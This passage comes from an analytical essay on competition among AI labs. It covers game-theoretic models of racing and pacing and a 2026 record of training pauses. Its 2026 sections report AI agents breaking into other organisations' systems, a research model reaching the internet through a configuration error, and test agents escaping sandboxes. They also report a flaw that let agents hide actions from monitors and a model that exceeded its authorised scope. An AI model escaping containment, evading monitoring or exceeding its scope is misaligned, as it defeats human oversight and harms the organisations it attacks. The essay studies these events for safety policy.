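
| Safety yield compared with the main scenario | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk when labs race | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | |
| One and a quarter times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
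| Twice | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

Risk falls in every row even though labs race faster. Some of the extra speed would make sense even without competition. When the yield rises by a quarter, labs under a common rule also raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and their risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

Better safety research can also slow the race. When its yield is three quarters of the main scenario's, racing labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research and face an 89 percent risk. An advance that restores the main scenario's yield cuts that share to 50 percent and lowers the risk to 75 percent. If the labs had stayed at 95 percent, the risk would have fallen only to 81 percent.

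When safety research yields more, labs may speed up or slow down. Waiting becomes more valuable because each month of research removes a larger part of the hazard ahead, but also less valuable because less hazard is left to remove. Near the main scenario's yield, these two effects roughly balance for racing labs. The real yield is unknown, so both the direction and the size of the response are uncertain.

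### Safety research that makes models more useful

In the discussion so far, a safety advance speeds labs up only by making it less dangerous to move fast. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which can speed up the race even if labs don't want to take more risk.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main historical case. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers and better at following instructions. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. It also mentions a separate possibility, discussed by Paul Christiano in 2023, that RLHF itself allowed labs to develop more advanced capabilities.

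A more favourable reading is that RLHF made safety part of a good product. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, θ was low or even negative, so labs didn't have to choose between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models got larger. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can even increase a reasonable developer's safety budget. If extra usefulness matters less once a model is already very useful, the developer can give up more of it for safety.

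Both readings can be true of different dangers. RLHF may have made chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to build a weapon, and also attracted money and users that brought more dangerous models sooner. We can't tell how large the second effect was without knowing how the industry would have developed without RLHF.

Gan's figures roughly indicate how much acceleration would cancel a safety gain. Suppose a method cuts the hazard by 10 percent throughout the takeoff period but also brings the second milestone forward. Gan values a month at about 8.3 percent, so the gain disappears if the milestone arrives slightly less than two months early.

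### What this means for publishing

In Gan's model, the prospect of rivals going faster isn't enough reason for a lab to keep a pure safety method secret. If one lab publishes a method that raises every lab's yield by a quarter, the risk falls from 75 to 66.1 percent even after they all speed up. Each lab's chance at the prize stays the same, and its expected value rises by about 36 percent. If the lab keeps the method to itself and nobody changes speed, the risk falls only to about 71.5 percent and the lab's expected value rises by 14 percent.

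The answer changes if the method also speeds up capability research. By the same formulas, publishing is better for the lab only if the method brings a user's second milestone forward by less than about two months, but it is safer for the public up to about three months. Between two and three months, a selfish lab would keep the method secret even though publishing it would be safer for the public. Beyond three months, secrecy is better for both, at least among these three labs.

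A safety paper can also reveal how capable a lab's unreleased models are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and cut more corners if they learn that they are close. In its model of the race, openness is often safer overall, unless a tiny lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

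*Notes on risk compensation* recommends work that reduces the risk from systems labs already plan to deploy, without making much more dangerous systems look acceptable. It also recommends evaluations that show developers risks they have underestimated, which gives them a reason to hold back. Overstating a method's benefits encourages them to take more risk. In the essay's model with k = 0, a lab that thinks safety work is twice as effective as it is faces an 86 percent risk instead of 63 percent. A lab that publishes a method should therefore report where the method fails as prominently as where it works.

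## What happened when labs held back in practice?

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone loses part of its chance at the prize to its rivals. Labs have held back models and training runs several times since 2022, so we can look for that loss in practice. The record is patchy because most of it comes from the labs themselves, and they rarely estimate the loss.

### Two early cases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI says it spent the intervening months testing the model and making it safer. It also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race among labs. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI didn't wait. Some of the public had already used GPT-4 before the March release, because Microsoft put an early version into its Bing chatbot in February.

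OpenAI lost little that an outsider could see by waiting these seven months. No rival released a comparable model in the meantime, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT, based on an older model, in November 2022.

Anthropic probably lost ground commercially by delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. It finished training a first version in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had been out for three and a half months and was already the best-known chatbot. We can't tell whether Claude would have become as popular if it had come out first. The delay also did little to slow the field, because the rush to build chatbots began as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT.

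### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

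Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, disagreed. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he believes AI companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice.

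The new condition requires little of Anthropic if American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. Supporters of voluntary policies had also hoped that governments would find it easier to require a practice once several labs had adopted it. A practice can be useful without being a binding promise, but it is harder to present as normal after a lab drops it.

### The record for 2026

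The table lists the main cases of 2026. It includes only decisions that held something back, not extra spending on safety.

| When | Lab | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | Stronger cyber safeguards |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models intended for release | 2 weeks | Security and monitoring |
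| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | Evidence that its models were aligned |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Security and alignment |
| Disclosed in September | Meta | A Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
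| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment |

Most of the decisions before the last row followed an accident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that broke into other organisations' systems during the year. After an accident like this, a lab has selfish reasons to stop and fix the cause, including avoiding lawsuits and another break-in. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that labs will make sacrifices mainly to benefit others.

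Mythos is an exception, because Anthropic withheld it before any accident. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it between February and June. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April. Rivals didn't wait. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so withholding it gave defenders some extra time but could not protect them for long.

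### OpenAI in August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

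The halt was partial, with smaller training runs and evaluations continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research. In Gan's model, this is the better use of a pause because the benefit comes from what the lab learns.

A second reason for the pause was GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", a level of cyberattack capability that the company considers especially dangerous under its safety rules.

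OpenAI says that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It says monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the model activity being monitored. Unlike a pause, this overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does. If monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed for all of a lab's research, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to about 19 under Gan's formula. The lab would lose about twice as much time as in a two-week pause. The real loss should be smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its research in this way.

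Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI started rolling out Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, so OpenAI gave up some sales to security specialists. The limited rollout delayed most other customers only briefly.

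### OpenAI in September and October

OpenAI's September training pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them, which leaves open whether a harder way exists.

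Some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, without knowing it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. This is a clear positive externality because OpenAI paid for the search and any company that uses Brotli can install the fix.

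Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had ranked Astra joint first in early September, with a score of 53. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI's pause can't have caused this, because Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when the pause began. Any effect of a training pause on a lab's ranking would come later, when the models it delayed would have been released.

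There is also no visible loss of revenue. At the end of September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* reported a large rise since August, though it relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI said at the time that the pause hurt it competitively, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably did too. That model was due in October, and according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. A model that exceeds its instructions could also harm paying customers, so OpenAI gets part of the benefit of withholding it.

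### Anthropic and Meta

On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. The pause didn't stop Anthropic from releasing models. It released Fable 5.1 the day after the post, two days before OpenAI launched Astra.

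Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. A lab can therefore delay its own model without supporting a common rule, especially if it thinks the problem is specific to that model.

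### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for caution not forced by an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted proactively, and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. The delay also wasn't conditional on what other labs did, unlike the slowdown Anthropic had offered in June.

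The company is using the time mainly to prevent theft of its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says this number is typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. If so, labs that haven't made such a search probably still have many of the same weaknesses.

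*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay may last longer than six weeks if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Gan's formulas give a sense of how much a six-week pause could reduce risk, although they describe a future takeoff period. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 71 percent if all three labs paused for six weeks at the start, and to just under 74 percent if only one did.

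Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October, before it sold shares, in which it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

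Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). The article reports that on 9 November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic says respond up to 30 percent faster than the previous versions and cost 20 percent less. Customers will notice the pretraining delay only when the next model is late.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei calls the launch setbacks "costly delays". The pause could cost Anthropic revenue sooner, but the company hasn't said how much.

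Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but it is hard to tell whether investors were rewarding its caution. They could already have read about the delay in the prospectus. On the same day, MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The price had also been volatile. Anthropic's value peaked at 2 trillion dollars on 19 November, its first day of trading, and had settled at around 1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

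Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, but not for safety research. This wait is a much smaller concession than the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the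 actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

### Did the frontier slow down?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, so the frontier was still close to its trend after OpenAI's August pause.

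Such a short pause could hardly have shown up in the index. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, close to the 0.4-point difference between two editions of Epoch's table for the same model. Six weeks would be about 1.6 points, but the index follows the best model from any lab, so one lab's delay doesn't lower it if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. The September score also came too early to reflect the later pauses.

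Even a visible change would be hard to attribute to the pauses, because we can't observe how fast AI would have progressed without them. Comparing labs that paused with labs that didn't wouldn't solve this, since labs tended to pause after accidents, and those with the most capable models may have more accidents. Counting accidents before and after a pause could also mislead, because a lab that has just had an accident will probably look harder for others.

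Meanwhile, progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

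If the estimate is right, a six-week delay offsets only a small part of the increase. A lab that works at twice its old speed but makes no progress for six weeks of the year still advances about 1.8 times as fast as before.

It is also hard to check whether the labs used their pauses well. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

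### Does caution win staff and customers?

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, a lab can recover part of the cost of caution by attracting staff and customers. In a post on X in October, he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

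On recruitment, the main evidence is Amodei's claim that rivals take more interest in a responsible practice once candidates mention it. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason, and that this almost always works.

The account is plausible but has gaps. His request may lead rival companies to hear this reason more often than they otherwise would. He also hears mostly from people who accepted, so his sample would not include someone who went to a faster lab because Anthropic seemed too cautious. If, as Mowshowitz worries, candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, the account would exaggerate the effect further. Better evidence would show how often candidates with several offers chose each lab, before and after one of the labs adopted a practice.

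Some independent evidence suggests that AI workers do care about caution. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some argued it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. One employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that recruits people on its reputation for safety can lose them when they stop believing in that reputation, which gives it a reason to be careful, but only if enough people leave to matter.

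The evidence on customers is mixed. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily, which cites Axios. That suggests some people reward a company for standing on principle. But the heavy publicity around the refusal may also explain the rise, and the refusal concerned how a customer could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic develops AI.

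Strict safeguards can also drive customers away. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are. Scientists notice immediately when a filter refuses a legitimate question, but no one sees an attack it prevented.

### Do rivals copy it?

The best example of labs copying a competitor's caution is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have encouraged the other two, but governments were asking labs for such policies at the same time, so we can't attribute the later ones to Anthropic alone.

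Labs can also follow each other towards weaker rules. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its competitive position. Each lab's standards now depend partly on what the others do, so either stricter or weaker standards could spread from lab to lab.

According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI matched one of Anthropic's commitments soon after Amodei's September 2026 essay, promising to let in outside evaluators. Like the other labs' endorsements of a slower pace, this was a small sacrifice compared with a delay.

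On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI said in a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

The timing makes it hard to say who influenced whom. OpenAI paused training in August, before Amodei's first essay on pacing, and already used the word "pacing" in the title of its statement that month. Anthropic's delay came three months later. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI, or both may have responded to the same series of accidents.

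A rival can also copy a commitment without copying the care behind it. Mowshowitz praises the promise of outside evaluators, but says labs aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He thinks Anthropic could game such a requirement too, and points out that it wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

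## Can rivals keep a slower pace without an outside rule?

Each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it, so no lab can respond when a rival slows down or speeds up. Real labs watch one another and change their plans every few months. In the repeated version of the safeguard example, a lab that cheated once lost the others' cooperation for good, which was enough to make cheating unprofitable. The same penalty might also keep rivals to a slower pace.

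*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

### Two labs and a safety threshold

At every moment, each lab chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (top speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The hazard of a catastrophe is zero until the more capable lab passes a safety threshold. This threshold rises as research and institutions improve, at a fixed speed g that is slower than the labs' top speed. A catastrophe would end both labs' profits.

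Each lab cares only about its profit, which grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of progress at top speed raises a lab's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Labs discount future profits by 15 percent a year, safety advances at half of top speed, and the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as capability passes the threshold. Both labs start at the threshold, and each permanently chooses either to race at top speed or to pace itself by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. The table shows the present value of a lab's future profits, in years of current profit.

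| | Hazard 4% a year | Hazard 8% a year | Hazard 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Both labs race | 11.1 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| The lab races, its rival paces | 25.0 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| The lab paces, its rival races | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Pacing halves a lab's speed, which costs it 10 points of profit growth a year. If its rival paces too, the lab gets 5 of those points back, because the rival takes less business from it. A lab therefore gives up 10 points a year by pacing alone and 5 by pacing together, and it compares that loss with the hazard it avoids. This gives two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 5 and 10 percent in the example. They separate three regions once the labs can respond to each other:

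- With a hazard below 5 percent, only racing is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither lab would want to change on its own.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the first region, the labs race because racing makes both of them richer, so better trust between them wouldn't help. But a hazard of 4 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, which the public might refuse to accept. According to the paper, labs would find it easier to keep a slower pace if they counted some of society's losses as well as their own.

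Fast growth also makes restraint harder. If a year at top speed doubled a lab's profit, and a rival's progress took away half as much growth as the lab's own progress added, the cutoffs would rise to about 17 and 35 percent a year. The sums stay finite only if the labs also discount the future much more heavily. So labs in a booming market may keep racing at a hazard that would lead labs in a slower-growing market to stop.

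### Why the leader waits for the follower

The pacing strategy also covers cases where one lab is ahead. The lab behind goes at top speed until it catches up. If the leading lab is at the threshold, it advances as the threshold rises. If it is above the threshold, it pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, though it sometimes races a little further first.

Only the most capable model creates a hazard, so the follower can race without adding danger. The leader lets the follower catch up because once they are level, both labs will keep the slower pace and their profits will be safe. If the leader races ahead instead, the hazard lasts as long as the race.

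The leader waits only if it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader lets the follower catch up, but the follower keeps racing, and the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Although this loss is small, a leader that expects it will race instead of waiting.

Labs may also wait until a pause is no longer worthwhile to them. In the example with an 8 percent hazard, two evenly matched labs that are already above the threshold pause if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If it will take longer, they keep racing, because waiting would lose them too much growth and they would face the hazard anyway.

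A lab's quick response to cheating deters its rival from trying it. At 8 percent, a lab that races while its rival keeps pacing gets 12.5. If the rival immediately races too, the lab gets only 7.7, so it prefers the 10 it gets when both pace. The paper shows that the labs can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will never slow down. But if a lab carried it out, the public would face a permanent hazard because one company had cheated.

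The same quick response doesn't help labs that already expect each other to race. A lab that keeps the slower pace against a rival that always races gets 4.3 instead of 7.7. The model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the labs reach.

### What faster safety progress changes

If safety advances at three quarters of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent. At nine tenths, they fall to 1 and 2 percent. With a hazard of 4 percent, racing would be the only equilibrium at half speed, racing and pacing would both be equilibria at three quarters, and pacing would be the only one at nine tenths. Faster safety progress helps because a lab can stay safe while giving up less speed.

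This works so well only because the hazard jumps at the threshold. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, labs that race only slightly faster than safety advances take a long time to reach serious danger. The gain from racing and the danger it brings then shrink together, so racing can remain an equilibrium.

Suppose, in the same example, that the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold, measured in years of top-speed progress. When safety advances at half of top speed, racing remains an equilibrium as long as each year of excess adds less than about 4.3 percentage points to the annual hazard. When safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, the limit is 1.7 points. The limit falls towards 1 point as the pace of safety progress approaches top speed, so if each year of excess adds less than 1 point, labs that expect each other to race will do so however fast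 safety advances.

This model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whether or not the labs invest in it. In Gan's model, by contrast, much of the learning depends on labs using computing power for safety research. Two labs could agree to a slower pace but each leave the safety work to the other, and the threshold would then rise more slowly than either expected.

### Models that rivals can't see

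Labs have models that outsiders haven't seen, and a rival can't respond to what it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, finished GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new model becomes visible, and starts to create profit and danger, only after a fixed lag. A lab that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival finds out. Once the rival does, both race at the same speed, so the lab that cheated stays ahead.

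The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier example. The safe speed is again half the top speed, and the hazard jumps at the threshold.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag at which the labs can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profits, the hazard and the discount rate all moved ten times as fast, the lags would be a tenth as long, from about a week to ten months. A lag of seven months would then make pacing unstable unless the danger was well above the lower cutoff.

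*Racing to Ruin*, the July paper by Fudenberg and Koh, adds the problem of trust. Each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped has two opposite effects. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and stop too. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

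In one of the paper's examples, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, and racing is so dangerous that the accumulated hazard reaches 1 in a single period. If news of a stop takes three periods on average to arrive, both firms can stop at the outset. If it takes one period, they can't, because each would rather wait and see. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if a larger one would help.

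### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a later version of *The Suicide Region*, is much more pessimistic. Two players, which can be firms or states, compete to deploy AGI first. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is what each player loses in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

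first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

A catastrophe harms both players equally, so D cancels out when a player compares being first with being second. The player therefore deploys if πV is greater than I, however bad a catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, and a larger D makes it wider.

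For example, suppose V is 100, π is 80 percent, D is 1,000 and I is 10. The player that deploys first can expect to lose 130 and the other 200, so each would rather deploy than let the other do it.

The most important assumption in this comparison is that one player or the other will deploy, so a player's restraint never leads its rival to hold back too. Suppose instead that if one player waits, there is a probability q that the other also waits and nobody deploys, which is worth zero to both. The expected loss from waiting is then 200 × (1 − q), and waiting is better if q is above 35 percent. If D doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to 17.5 percent. A worse catastrophe now makes restraint easier, which reverses Tan's result.

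Other assumptions also make the conclusions differ. In Tan's model, deployment is a single irreversible decision, and the player who comes second gets nothing. The labs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, and they earn profits while they wait, so they have profits to protect.

Tan defends the bleaker assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. This seems right for two labs weeks from finishing, but much less so for the years before that, when a lab can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could ease the race at this earlier stage. If the leader knew that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time, it could stop and work on safety. But a lab that learned its rival was about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

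### Learning how far apart the labs are

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of their work on information hazards, studies this problem for two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state divides its effort between safety and performance. The paper compares the risk when neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, when each knows only its own, and when each knows both.

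A state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from cutting safety, because it would probably lose anyway, and the leader then has room to be careful. If the states learn that they are nearly even in the race, each sees that a small cut in safety could decide who wins.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead matters. In the paper's main example, the two effects are equal when a performance lead of about 7 percent of the range of possible capabilities raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent. If small leads matter more than that, the risk is higher when both states know everything than when each knows only its own capability, and if they matter less, the risk is lower. States that don't know their own capability never run a higher risk than states that do, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

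Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the missile race, because Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the United States believed them. The United States discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

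If American AI labs are only a few months apart, publishing the exact capability of each lab's unreleased models could make them race harder. But labs can't keep to a slower pace unless they find out quickly when a rival has sped up. An inspector could report that a lab had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how capable its models were, which would reassure rivals with less risk of speeding up the race.

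### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whether its rival races or slows down. In the kind of coordination game relevant here, a lab does best by slowing down if its rival slows down and racing if its rival races. Labs in this coordination game therefore need only reassurance that the other will slow down, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma need a reason not to cheat even when they fully trust each other.

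In the earlier table, if the labs must choose once and for all, an 8 percent hazard gives a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is worth more than pacing whether the rival paces (12.5 against 10) or races (7.7 against 4.3). A 12 percent hazard gives a coordination game, since racing against a pacing rival is then worth only 8.3, less than pacing alongside it. Tan describes a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the expected loss from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

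Quick responses can have the same effect at a lower hazard. If the labs can see each other's speed and react at once, neither can get the 12.5 at 8 percent any longer, and each in effect chooses between 10 if both pace and 7.7 if both race. Monitoring could therefore change the game itself, as well as help the labs play it.

We can't tell from executives' statements whether the labs are in a coordination game. Hassabis and Amodei say they would prefer a pause that every competitor joins. We would expect that in a coordination game, but a lab that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to pause.

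A lab's response to a confirmed slowdown by a rival would be better evidence. If the lab slows down too, even though it could take the lead, it is probably in a coordination game or afraid of how its rival would respond. The events of 2026 don't quite meet this test. Anthropic and Google both unveiled models during OpenAI's September pause, but those models must have been nearly finished when it began, and neither lab could have known how long it would last. It would be much stronger evidence of a prisoner's dilemma if a lab learned that a rival was pausing for several months, verified the pause, and still increased its own training.

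It would also help to know how labs respond to offers of inspection. A lab that only wants reassurance loses little by letting others check its speed, as long as they accept the same checks. Delaying or limiting the checks could mean that a lab wants to keep the option of cheating, or that it is honest but worried about its trade secrets.

Even if the labs are in a coordination game, they may not coordinate. People in the SAFE/UNSAFE experiment often chose UNSAFE even at the higher risks, where both players would have earned the most by staying SAFE.

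### Embedded evaluators

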